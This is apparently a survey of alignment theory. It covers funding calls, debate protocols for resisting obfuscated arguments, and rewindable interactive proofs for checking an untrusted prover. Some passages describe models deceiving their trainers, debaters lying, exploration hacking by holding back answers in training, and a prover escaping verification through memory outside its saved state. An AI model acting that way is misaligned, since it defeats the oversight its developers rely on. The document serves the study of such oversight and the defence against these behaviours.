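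NSF wanted a precise safety specification and rigorous evidence, such as a mathematical proof, that a system meets it. But every proposal also needed a plan to validate the result through simulation, prototyping and integration with an actual system. If a proposal had no validation section, NSF returned it unread. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out most of what a cryptographer would offer. It announced awards totaling $10.9 million. ExecutiveGov reports that the money went to 11 projects, an average of almost $1 million each. Several were about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

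On 14 December 2023, OpenAI announced a $10 million grant programme with former Google head Eric Schmidt. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, gave the deadline as 18 February 2024. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. OpenAI welcomed people new to alignment and promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline (OpenAI, *Superalignment Fast Grants*).

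The call included no theory problem, however. Its only question on oversight was how AI systems could help people evaluate the outputs of other AI systems. Fewer than 2% of applicants succeeded, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). By comparison, UK AISI funded about 7% of applications to the Alignment Project.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has run its own calls, including SAFE-AI, which Open Philanthropy recommended to anyone interested in white-box estimation. A later call, in 2026, was for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. According to an online listing, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, it was open to applicants worldwide until 17 May and offered two tiers of funding, up to $1 million and $1 million to more than $5 million,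 for projects of one to three years.

Coefficient Giving's calls in 2026 have been less useful to theorists. UC Santa Cruz's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) advertised a call in March for projects that build capacity in the field, such as by helping new people enter it. Applications under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February, and the funder is winding down the fund behind them. Another technical call may follow, since MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers fellows the chance to draft a section of a future request for proposals. Fellows also help process unsolicited proposals, so a theorist may not have to wait for a call. Coefficient Giving's $108 million grant to Resolution is more than two and a half times what it planned to spend on all 21 areas in 2025, so a theorist may now be better off seeking a job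 at Resolution than applying for a grant.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Money | Who could apply | How exactly it stated problems | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million | Researchers and organisations, including newcomers | 21 areas, one with a precise estimation problem | Mostly experiments, or theory tested on networks |
| ARC prize, 2022 | $274,000 awarded | Anyone with a proposal | One problem, stated informally | A training strategy that survives counterexamples |
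| NSF, 2023–24 | $20 million | US universities and non-profits | Applicants wrote their own specification | A guarantee and its validation |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | $10 million | Labs, non-profits, individuals and students | Broad directions | Technical research |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, per project | Researchers, teams and institutions worldwide | Broad aims | Technical research |
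| Aaronson's group | $1.65 million over three years | PhD students and postdocs | A field, with problems to be found | Theoretical research |
| ARC visiting post | A ten-week post | People with strong mathematics | ARC's current agenda | Work on that agenda |
| UK AISI, 2025–26 | Over £27 million | Researchers worldwide | 44 entries, a few of them exact | Tangible results, with milestones |

All the calls in the table have closed, but the funders may use similar terms again. The large calls suit a theorist who already works with experimenters or needs to pay several people. A prize suits an idea that somebody can write up in a few weeks, but it is a poor way to support a two-year attempt at a lower bound, because an entrant who fails is paid nothing for the work. A short visit suits a theorist who doesn't yet know whether the field has problems worth a change of career.

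The criteria suggest several ways a theorist's application could fail, most obviously by offering only a theorem. Open Philanthropy required theorists to check that real networks do not commonly violate their claims, and NSF required validation even when the guarantee was a proof. A theorist could meet such conditions by finding an experimental collaborator and choosing one assumption to test. For example, a theorist who proves a result for networks with independent random weights could measure how much the estimate changes as training makes the weights depend on one another.

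Another mistake is to propose too much. Open Philanthropy put daggers on new moonshot agendas for superintelligence and on conceptual work, including theories of agency. It thought that moonshots had failed to make clear progress and that conceptual work had attracted more intellectual interest than its tractability justified. In both areas, it doubted that it could tell useful proposals from misguided ones. A theorist with a broad new framework would have done better to apply with one consequence of it that an outsider could check. For moonshots, it also offered planning grants of three or six months to develop the idea and find partners.

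Which call suits a proposal also depends on the adversary it assumes. A proposal to defend models against someone who tampers with their weights would have suited Open Philanthropy's area on backdoors, but NSF would have ruled it out of scope. A guarantee about rare accidents in a medical system would have suited NSF's call better than Open Philanthropy's, which mainly sought ways to prevent AI systems from pursuing their own goals. Questions about arbitrary circuits, such as the no-coincidence conjecture, fit neither call well, and a theorist who wants to work on one would probably do better with a post at ARC or in Aaronson's group.

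## Making debate sound against obfuscated arguments

The central problem in the theory of debate is to design rules that let an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent. Developers expect to train debaters by having a model argue against itself, so rules that work only when the honest side is far more powerful would be little use. Theorists have tried several protocols since 2018, the latest in October 2026.

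### From unlimited debaters to efficient ones

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei showed that debaters with unlimited computing power can lead a polynomial-time judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) restates the result, saying that debates of polynomial length with such a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

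Suppose Alice claims that White can force a win in a board game within 200 moves. The judge cannot search all the possible games, but Alice and Bob can play one, with Alice as White, and the judge only has to see who won. If the claim is true, a perfect Alice wins whatever Bob does, and if it is false, a perfect Bob can always stop her. This argument doesn't depend on how the judge decides who has won, so it relativizes, unlike the proof that IP = PSPACE, and a person's judgement can take the place of the rules of the game.

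Real AI systems do not play perfectly, and in 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that this can let a dishonest debater win. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but he would have to factor x to say which. If he picks an interval at random, he will probably pick one without a factor, and Alice will win because her claim about that interval is true.

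This is an obfuscated argument. If each round has ten subclaims and one of them is false, Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the flaw after six rounds by guessing. This example is harmless because the judge could also run the fast test on x. Obfuscated arguments are dangerous on subjects where the judge has no such shortcut.

*Doubly-efficient debate* (2023) was the first repair, and it is efficient for the debaters as well as the judge. One debater writes out an entire argument, the other points to a faulty step, and the judge checks that step. The second debater can find the fault because he can go through every step himself. However, the protocol solves a more limited class of problems, as Li, Xun and colleagues note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). If the full argument has a trillion steps, the debaters have to be able to carry out a trillion steps. Researchers originally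 hoped that debaters could defend arguments too long for anyone to write out, by expanding only the parts in dispute.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate restores this hope for some problems, because Bob can give honest probabilities for the subclaims even when he doesn't know where the flaw is.

Alice, the prover, first answers the question with yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random number generator then draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round then has six steps:

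1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule that everyone has agreed on turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The random number generator draws one combination, and the rule turns it into an answer of 1 (true) or 0 (false).
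5. Alice earns that answer minus Bob's earlier probability if she said "too low", the reverse if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains.
6. Alice picks the subclaim whose probability she thinks is most wrong, and it becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a person judges the claim, and their answer replaces the random one in step 5. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ each round, so Bob loses the most if the human judge catches him.

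Suppose the claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure, and at least two of three trials must support it. All three do, and Alice says so. Take ρ = 1.5 and a debate with one split, after which a person judges one trial. The initial reward is then worth 4/9, and the stakes are 2/3 in the first round and 1 in the last. Bob lies and gives the claim a probability of 20%, and Alice says this is too low.

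He can now keep up the lie by putting 20% on all three trials holding up and dividing the other 80% equally among the three cases in which only one does. Each trial then has a probability of about 47%, and Alice can pick any of them and say "too low" again. He can instead switch to the truth and give every trial 100%, which contradicts his 20%. The table gives Alice's average payoff for each option.

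| What Bob does | Initial reward | First round | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about the claim and the trials | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lies about the claim, then tells the truth | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

Bob does best by telling the truth from the start.

Now suppose Alice is the liar. She claims a conclusion that needs all three of its steps to be true, but one step is false and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess the false step, and Alice would win two times out of three. Under the new rules, Bob gives the conclusion 0% and puts equal weight on the three cases in which exactly one step fails, so each step has a 2/3 probability of being true. Alice earns nothing at the start and nothing in the first round, because Bob's estimates are consistent. In the last round,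 if she says "too low", she gains 1/3 with probability 2/3 and loses 2/3 with probability 1/3, so she breaks even on average. She also breaks even if she says "too high", so obfuscation gains her nothing on average.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems cover questions for which the right answer, whether yes or no, has a supporting argument that a polynomial-time checker could verify with the help of human judgement. These questions resemble the class NP ∩ coNP with a human oracle. It must also be possible to split the argument, over d rounds, into pieces small enough for a person to judge.

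It also matters that Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and that the argument is *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any way of assigning probabilities to the answers that makes each subclaim, considered separately, wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the drug example, ρ is 1.5. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a claim and a majority is enough, ρ is 4.

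- **Completeness:** Suppose each condition holds on all but a fraction γ of questions. Then Alice has an honest strategy that earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions.
- **Soundness:** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. This Bob is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can consult Alice's strategy at every gate. Here n is the length of the question and η is an error that the designer chooses.

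In the drug example, the threshold 1/ρ^(d+1) is 4/9, or about 0.44, which is what Alice earned against a truthful Bob. If Alice is right on only 90% of questions, she can earn at most 0.40 + η against a good Bob. When η is small enough, her trainers can see from the payoff that something is wrong. If η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and the two conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at every approximate *Stackelberg equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, Alice commits to the best strategy she can find, knowing that Bob will see it and respond as well as he can.

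The completeness proof tracks what an honest Alice earns from round to round. Let e be the error in Bob's probability for the current claim, and let f be the probability that his estimates for the subclaims lead to the wrong answer. Alice earns e − f in this round, in units of the round's stakes. Stability implies that at least one subclaim has an error of f/ρ or more. The stakes in the next round are ρ times as high, so she can recover the missing f there, and Bob can only delay the penalty for a lie, not reduce it.

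Without stability, he can. Suppose the conclusion still needs all three steps, but all three are true and Alice is honest. Bob gives the conclusion 20% and spreads the remaining 80% over the three cases in which one step fails, so he gives each step 73%. With the same stakes as before, Alice earns 0.09 at the start and 0.27 from the human judge. Her total of 0.36 is below the threshold, so her trainers cannot distinguish her from a liar. With a hundred necessary steps, Bob could hide the same lie in errors of less than 1% each.

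The protocol is sound without either condition. The lying Alice with one false step also made an unstable argument, and she still gained nothing. Stability is therefore necessary for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe. If the best argument for a true answer is unstable, the trainers do not get that answer, but they do not reward a false one either.

The soundness theorem only shows that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by *online gradient descent*, which corrects a guess in small steps. He starts by giving every combination of answers equal probability. Whenever some small test that uses Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the proof corrects them in the direction the test indicates. A bounded number of corrections is enough, and Bob's circuit encodes them. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody can compute in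 less than exponential time, so trainers have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good Bob.

### The error in the first version

The first preprint of the prover-estimator debate paper came out in June 2025. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in its main theorem. The error came from the definition of stability, and all three are now co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

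The first version limited the conditional probability that a subclaim is wrong, given the answers already drawn for the subclaims before it. The corrected version limits each subclaim's overall (marginal) probability of being wrong and allows the errors to be correlated in any way.

The difference is large even with three trials and a majority rule. Suppose all three trials support the drug. If each answer is wrong with probability at most 10%, whatever came before, the probability that at least two are wrong is at most 2.8%. Now let Bob put 5% on each of the three cases in which exactly two answers are wrong. Each answer still has a marginal error of 10%, but the conclusion is wrong 15% of the time. If the first answer is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 50%. Because the debate continues with only one subclaim and one number for it, a protocol can limit the marginal errors without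 limiting the conditional ones.

| | First preprint, June 2025 | Corrected version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stability limits | Conditional errors | Marginal errors |
| Effect of an error ε in the subclaims | At most ε/2 in the conclusion | At most ρε in the conclusion |
| Honest Alice's payoff | At least (1 − ε)/n | At least 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Limit on any Alice's payoff | p/n + η | p/ρ^(d+1) + η |
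| Size of Bob's circuit | O(q·2^(2q)·n·d²/η²) | O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) |
| Correct answers at equilibrium | More than 1 − 4ε | More than 1 − 5ε |

The extra factor of 2^q in Bob's size is about a thousand when Alice splits claims into ten parts. The change in the second row matters more. Errors halved in every round in the first version, but under the corrected definition they can never shrink, because if some combination of errors overturns the conclusion, Bob can put all of ε on that combination. So ρ is at least 1 for every argument that could be wrong. The first version also offered a general way to make arguments stable by collecting enough independent evidence, but this method was designed to achieve a factor of 1/2, so it cannot carry over unchanged.

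### A simpler protocol and a matching limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, the lead designer of prover-estimator debate, published a protocol that handles the same class of problems without an estimator. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim for the next round. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

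Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support some statistical assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a lie. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the assumption, one lie could be enough to create a false majority. Bob might then have only a 2% chance of finding it, but he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

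For other rules, Bob finds the right probabilities by solving a linear program. He gives each subclaim a weight, making the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals ρ in the corrected definition of stability. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so he picks one with probability at least 1/ρ.

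Over d rounds, Bob reaches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so he almost certainly catches one within O(ρ^d log n) repetitions. With 99 subclaims per round, three rounds and ρ = 4, the argument has almost a million subclaims at the bottom level, but ρ^d is only 64.

The guarantee also holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over many questions. Honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each debater can follow the prescribed honest strategy without knowing what the other will do. In prover-estimator debate, the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way, and Li and colleagues expect that to make training less stable.

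Any protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box provably needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim. This bound holds for each question, even when it is split up in the best way, so a cleverer debate format cannot lower it. To do better, theorists would have to assume something about how human judgement works.

Neither protocol helps much with an ordinary mathematical proof. If Alice's argument depends on all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, and the debaters gain nothing over searching the whole argument. Both protocols suit questions where many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, and nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for AI safety are like this.

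### How few bits the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied the effort needed to judge a debate, which is separate from the effort needed to repeat one. They define the *debate query complexity* of a function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right answer.

The main tool is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of logic gates computes the function. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, Alice's value for its output, and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

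The same trick works on the judge's own computation. Alice can also write out the judge's evaluation of the debate, however long it is, and Bob can challenge one step of it. The functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with fixed advice for each input length. This means the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any problem that efficient debate can solve. Letting the judge toss coins does not reduce that number further for PSPACE.

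The number of bits the judge reads cannot fall much lower. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can depend on at most 2^ℓ positions, so a function that depends on all n bits of its input requires at least log n. Proving a much stronger lower bound will be hard. A proof that some explicit function in NP needs log n + 6 bits would imply that the function needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound known for such functions is about 5n. This problem is probably a poor choice for a theorist looking for a tractable one, but it offers a new way to approach circuit lower bounds.

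These debaters are all-powerful, so the result does not address obfuscated arguments. It is also compatible with the lower bound of Li and colleagues. The judge needs to look at only one place if Bob can always find the flaw, but otherwise the debaters have to repeat the debate until he comes across it. Counting bits may understate people's work, since one bit could represent a judgement that takes an expert a week.

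### The ten debate problems

UK AISI wrote its ten debate problems before the correction. Problems 1, 4, 5 and 6 depend on the old definition or the old bounds, so the institute needs to restate them. The other six still make sense as written. Before starting, a theorist should check *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), from a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), as well as the papers above.

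1. **Can anyone reduce the estimator's circuit size, or prove that the bound is tight?** *Advanced.* A restated problem should start from the corrected bound, with its factor of 2^(3q). The equilibrium result requires η to be about ε/ρ^(d+1), so the circuit grows with ρ^(2d+2). This is roughly the square of the new lower bound for black-box protocols. Nobody has closed that gap or shown that the factor of 2^(3q) is necessary. The problem has also lost much of its practical interest, because the newer protocol has no estimator.

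2. **Can a protocol bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without letting obfuscated arguments back in?** *Advanced.* In the October 2026 protocol, Bob challenges Alice's argument directly again. But he can only call it too sensitive or pick a subclaim. He cannot put forward an argument of his own, as debaters could in 2018.

3. **Can the prover manage with less accurate probabilities?** *Open.* Alice has to recognise which of Bob's estimates is furthest from the truth. The newer protocol avoids the issue by letting Bob choose the subclaim, while Alice only has to say which subclaims are true. That doesn't weaken the requirement in prover-estimator debate. Anyone who works on this should use the corrected proof, since in the first version Alice chose the subclaim by comparing conditional probabilities.

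4. **Does constructing the estimator require exponential time, and is (ε, ρ)-stability the right definition?** *Advanced.* The second half has the clearer answer. (ε, ρ)-stability was the definition behind the error, and the lower bound is good evidence that its replacement is the right one for black-box protocols. Nobody has proved that the estimator needs exponential time or found a faster construction. The newer protocol gives Bob an efficient strategy for the same class of problems, but this is not a counterexample, because he is no longer estimating probabilities.

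5. **Does avoiding intentional mistakes require less stability than avoiding accidental ones?** *Open.* UK AISI was concerned that most real arguments have at least one unstable point, such as a first step that interprets the question. Under the old definition, one such point was enough to break the guarantee. It matters less now. If a conclusion needs the interpretation to be right and most of a large body of unanimous evidence to hold up, ρ is just under 3, compared with just under 2 for the evidence alone. The restated problem should therefore be about arguments with many unstable points. Nobody has yet formalised the difference between a strategic mistake and an innocent one.

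6. **Are there theorems that turn unstable arguments in natural language into stable ones?** *Open.* The correction affects this problem most. The model for such theorems is error correction, in which a majority vote over several unreliable parts makes a reliable whole. Suppose an argument has ten necessary steps, so that ρ is 10. If 99 studies back each step and a majority is enough, ρ rises to almost 20, because Bob can claim that most of a step's studies fail together. Voting works against independent errors, and the corrected definition allows for correlated ones. A useful restatement would ask for a protocol in which Bob has to pay for inventing correlations that do not exist.

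7. **Can a protocol reach honesty or correctness while giving the players less computing power?** *Advanced.* The October 2026 protocol comes closest to solving any of the ten. It matches the lower bound for black-box protocols, up to a factor of log n for near-certainty. UK AISI set no target for how little computation would be enough, however, and the result is too new for independent experts to have confirmed it. Further progress would need assumptions about the structure of human judgement.

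8. **Can a protocol stop a debater from holding back its best answers during training?** *Open.* This is *exploration hacking*. A debater who never gives an answer cannot earn a reward for it, so equilibrium theorems alone do not rule it out.

9. **Can the estimator block questions that exploit systematic human error?** *Open.* Both protocols take the human answer at the bottom of the debate as correct, and Li and colleagues make no attempt to model a biased judge.

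10. **Do similar results hold for Bayesian forms of scalable oversight?** *Open.* In these, an AI system weighs hypotheses by their probability given the evidence. Exact calculation takes exponential time in general, even for networks of polynomial size. UK AISI suggests asking only that no efficient test can tell the system's outputs from the true probabilities. The estimator in prover-estimator debate already meets a standard of this kind, so its soundness proof is a natural place to begin.

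## Checking a computation when no prover can be trusted

In debate, one of the two systems has to argue for the truth, and the judge relies on it to find the flaw in a false argument. This may fail when both debaters are copies of one model, because a model that has learned to deceive its trainers may support the same false answer on both sides. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) asks whether a weak verifier can instead check the work of a single untrusted prover. In general it cannot, but theorists have found protocols for one large class of computations.

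### Why the proof has to relativize

IP = PSPACE shows that a weak verifier can check a single prover, but only on claims stated mathematically. Suppose a developer is training a model to write long contracts and wants to reward it only if an expert would approve every passage. A program can divide up the contract and combine the verdicts, but each verdict comes from a person. The same difficulty arises when a computation looks things up in a database as large as the web. Theorists treat both the expert and the database as oracles, which the verifier can consult only a few times.

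In June 2025, Irving and Simon Marshall, writing for UK AISI's alignment team, made this a condition: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize" (quoted by Chen and colleagues). *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, which is another reason to want guarantees that hold for any oracle.

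The condition excludes the two best-known theorems on interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP, because neither relativizes. In MIP = NEXP, a verifier who questions several provers that cannot communicate with each other can settle any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

No other theorem can fill the gap completely. Suppose an expert gives a million yes-or-no verdicts, and the output is whether the number of yeses is even. A prover that lies about one verdict changes the output, and a verifier who checks a thousand verdicts at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the lie. If the verdicts follow no pattern, she has to check nearly all of them. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan used an idea like this to prove that no interactive proof system can relativize for all computations. According to Guan and colleagues, efficient checking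 is impossible even if dishonest provers have limited computing power. In a debate, the honest side would point to the false verdict.

### Restricting the problem to robust computations

Chen and colleagues therefore considered only computations that are *ε-robust*, meaning that the output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If 70 of 100 reviewers approve a contract and more than half must approve it, the outcome stays the same with up to 19 wrong answers, so the computation is 0.19-robust. The even-or-odd count is not robust, because a single wrong answer changes it.

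The definition also has to cover computations in which one answer determines the next question. For example, a wrong answer about which country's law applies may lead to different follow-up questions. The definition counts the later answers as correct if they are right for the questions actually asked, so the early mistake counts as only one error, no matter how much of the later computation it changes. Computations with an important early step are therefore often not robust.

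Chen and colleagues argue that the restriction is natural when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on every one of their answers means little. They also suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy of this kind protects against scattered mistakes, but it does not make a deliberate lie easier to find. Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps, and 99 people judge each step. The prover can put all its lies into one step, where 50 are enough to reverse a unanimous vote. Those lies are about 5% of the 990 answers, so the verifier needs 22 random checks to have a two-in-three chance of finding one. With only one person per step, she could check all ten steps with ten questions. As with debate, the verifier gains most when many pieces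 of evidence support the same conclusion. The two conditions are closely related, since an ε-robust argument that a debater splits only once has a ρ of at most 1/ε.

Robustness also does not protect against an oracle that gives wrong answers. The protocols check only that the output follows from the experts' answers, so if the experts share a bias, the verifier will accept a biased output.

For robust computations, Chen and colleagues give two protocols, one that uses cryptography and one that needs a slower verifier. In the cryptographic protocol, the prover lists every oracle query with its answer and sends a short fingerprint of the list. It then proves by a standard method that the list leads to the claimed output. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries, has the prover reveal them, and checks the answers by sending the same queries to the oracle. The fingerprint stops the prover from changing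 the list after learning which entries the verifier picked. This works only if the prover cannot find two lists with the same fingerprint, so soundness depends on a hardness assumption and holds only against provers with limited computing power.

Without cryptography, the protocol is sound against any prover, but the verifier has to compute more. If no query depends on the answer to another, her running time is roughly εℓD + 1/ε + n, where ℓ is the number of oracle queries, D is the depth of the circuit and n is the length of the input. With ε = 5%, a million queries and a depth of 20, the first term is a million, so she saves the expert much time but may save little computing. She can reduce this term by using a smaller ε, which treats the computation as less robust than it is, but she then has to ask more questions. In this example, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term and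 the number of questions balance at about 4,500 each.

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that does not need robustness, for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The prover encodes all its queries in one polynomial and all the answers in another. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the verifier can test the answers at one random point with a single oracle query. In principle this covers any database, because a standard construction turns a table of bits into such a polynomial. However, the random point will almost never correspond to an entry in the table, so someone trusted has to compute the value there from the whole database. A human expert cannot do the equivalent, because such a point does not correspond to any real question.

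### Rewinding the prover

An AI developer checking a model controls the machine it runs on, unlike the verifier in most uses of cryptography, who does not control the prover's machine. She can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different question, and the model will have no memory of the first one. Guan and colleagues built a new proof system on this ability and call it a *rewindable interactive proof*.

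Rewinding a prover between questions keeps it from fitting its answers to earlier ones, much as police question two suspects in separate rooms so that neither can fit a story to the other's. Any protocol for several isolated provers also works with a single rewindable prover and is just as sound. The reverse conversion is possible but weakens soundness. A rewindable protocol with 100 queries and an error of 1/3 becomes a two-prover protocol whose error may be as high as 99.3%.

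The protocol for robust computations has five steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records the value at every gate, including each oracle query and its claimed answer.
2. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records give strings that differ in many places. It fixes this string but does not send it.
3. The verifier reads a few symbols of the string, and of others that the prover fixes later, to check that the claimed answers lead to the claimed output.
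4. She picks oracle gates at random and, with the prover's help, recovers the query and the claimed answer at each.
5. She puts those queries to the oracle and accepts only if every answer matches.

Before reading each symbol, the verifier rewinds the prover to its state just after it fixed the string. The prover's reply to one query therefore cannot depend on the others, so all its replies have to come from a single fixed string. Without rewinding, a dishonest prover could keep two records, a false one that leads to the output it wants and a true one to show the verifier whenever she checks an answer.

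If the computation is 5%-robust and the claimed output is false, more than 5% of the recorded answers must be wrong. One random check misses them with probability at most 0.95, and 22 checks all miss them with probability at most 0.95^22, or about 32%, just under the total allowed error of 1/3. The proof uses 36 checks because it allots only half of that error to the sampling step and the rest to the checks on the encoded record. These 36 checks are enough regardless of how many answers are recorded.

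Theorem 1.1 of the paper covers any circuit of S gates that takes n bits as input, returns m bits and keeps its oracle queries short (of polylogarithmic length). The verifier first preprocesses the circuit, which she has to do only once and which takes Õ(n + m + S) time. She can then check its output on any input for which it is ε-robust. The protocol relativizes and has these guarantees:

- **Completeness:** An honest prover always convinces the verifier of a correct output.
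- **Soundness:** A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, convinces her of an incorrect output with probability at most 1/3.
- **Verifier's cost:** She runs in Õ(n + m + 1/ε) time and makes O(1/ε) oracle queries.
- **Prover's cost:** An honest prover runs in O(n + m + S) + Õ(1/ε) time.
- **Interaction:** There are O(log(n + m + S)) rounds and Õ(1/ε) communication in total.

Here Õ hides factors polylogarithmic in n + m + S, and running times are measured in finite-field operations. The verifier can reduce the error by repeating the protocol, restoring the prover to its initial state each time. After 26 runs, the error is below one in a trillion.

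The verifier has to preprocess a general circuit because changing a single gate can change the output, so she must read the circuit at least once. After that, she can check it on as many inputs as she likes. The theorem doesn't depend on any hardness assumption, which matters more now that AI systems are producing claimed refutations of such assumptions.

### Two experiments

Guan and colleagues measured the protocol's running time on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a classifier that, like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment, guesses the digit from six pixels of an image. It is right 59.4% of the time. Each circuit runs the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and outputs whether the classifier guesses a given digit for more than half of them. They used 50 images and circuits with 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million) oracle gates.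 The table gives medians for some of these sizes, with the verifier's and prover's times as multiples of the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly.

| Oracle gates | Verifier's oracle queries | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2^16 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46.2× | 117× |
| 2^22 | 76 | 953 µs | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 2^24 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
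| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

The verifier made a median of about 76 queries across this range, with an error of 2^-40. The number is small because these circuits are very robust, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. By the same formula, an only 5%-robust circuit would have needed 555 queries.

The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million oracle gates. The comparison favored direct evaluation, which only had to look up stored answers, at less than a nanosecond each. If every answer required running a large model or asking a person, the verifier would be faster on much smaller circuits.

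The second experiment tested how much time rewinding saves on an ordinary computation with no oracle. Flock is a state-of-the-art system for proving that a computer has correctly evaluated BLAKE3, a hash function, on a large batch of inputs. It uses cryptographic commitments to stop the prover from changing its proof. Guan and colleagues replaced the commitments with rewinding, and their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock's. On the largest batch, the prover's time fell from 19.8 seconds to 10.6.

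Part of this gain comes from a lower security target. A dishonest Flock prover can retry in private until it finds a false proof that passes, so Flock is designed for 128 bits of security. A rewindable prover gets only one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it, so Guan and colleagues consider 40 bits enough. This lower target is reasonable for a developer who runs the prover herself, but it would not help a blockchain, where such proof systems are most common, because the people checking the proofs do not control the prover's machine.

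### Where the guarantee stops

Checking the MNIST circuits does not require the protocol. As Guan and colleagues point out, a verifier could estimate the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views herself. The protocol becomes useful when a circuit processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later queries, and the test circuits do neither. Guan and colleagues also chose images whose smallest circuit was at least 1/8-robust, so the experiment provides little evidence about how common robustness is.

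The prover is slow too, taking about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on the larger circuits. A slower oracle would reduce that ratio, but real models would add overhead that the experiments leave out. The protocol assumes that saving and restoring the prover takes no work, but the verifier restores it before every query, and each restore means copying the model's state.

Soundness fails if the prover has any memory outside the saved state. A model that can write to a file or send a message to another system could record the queries it has already received and adapt its later answers. The developer would have to isolate the model for the whole exchange, which is difficult if the model needs internet access to do its work.

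A developer who cannot isolate the prover might return to cryptography. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) describes non-interactive proofs for computations with bounded memory, under the learning with errors assumption. The prover can update its proof as the computation continues. The paper proves a further limit on public verification by a deterministic verifier, even for robust computations. Such a verifier uses no randomness, so a prover can work out in advance which answers the verifier will check.

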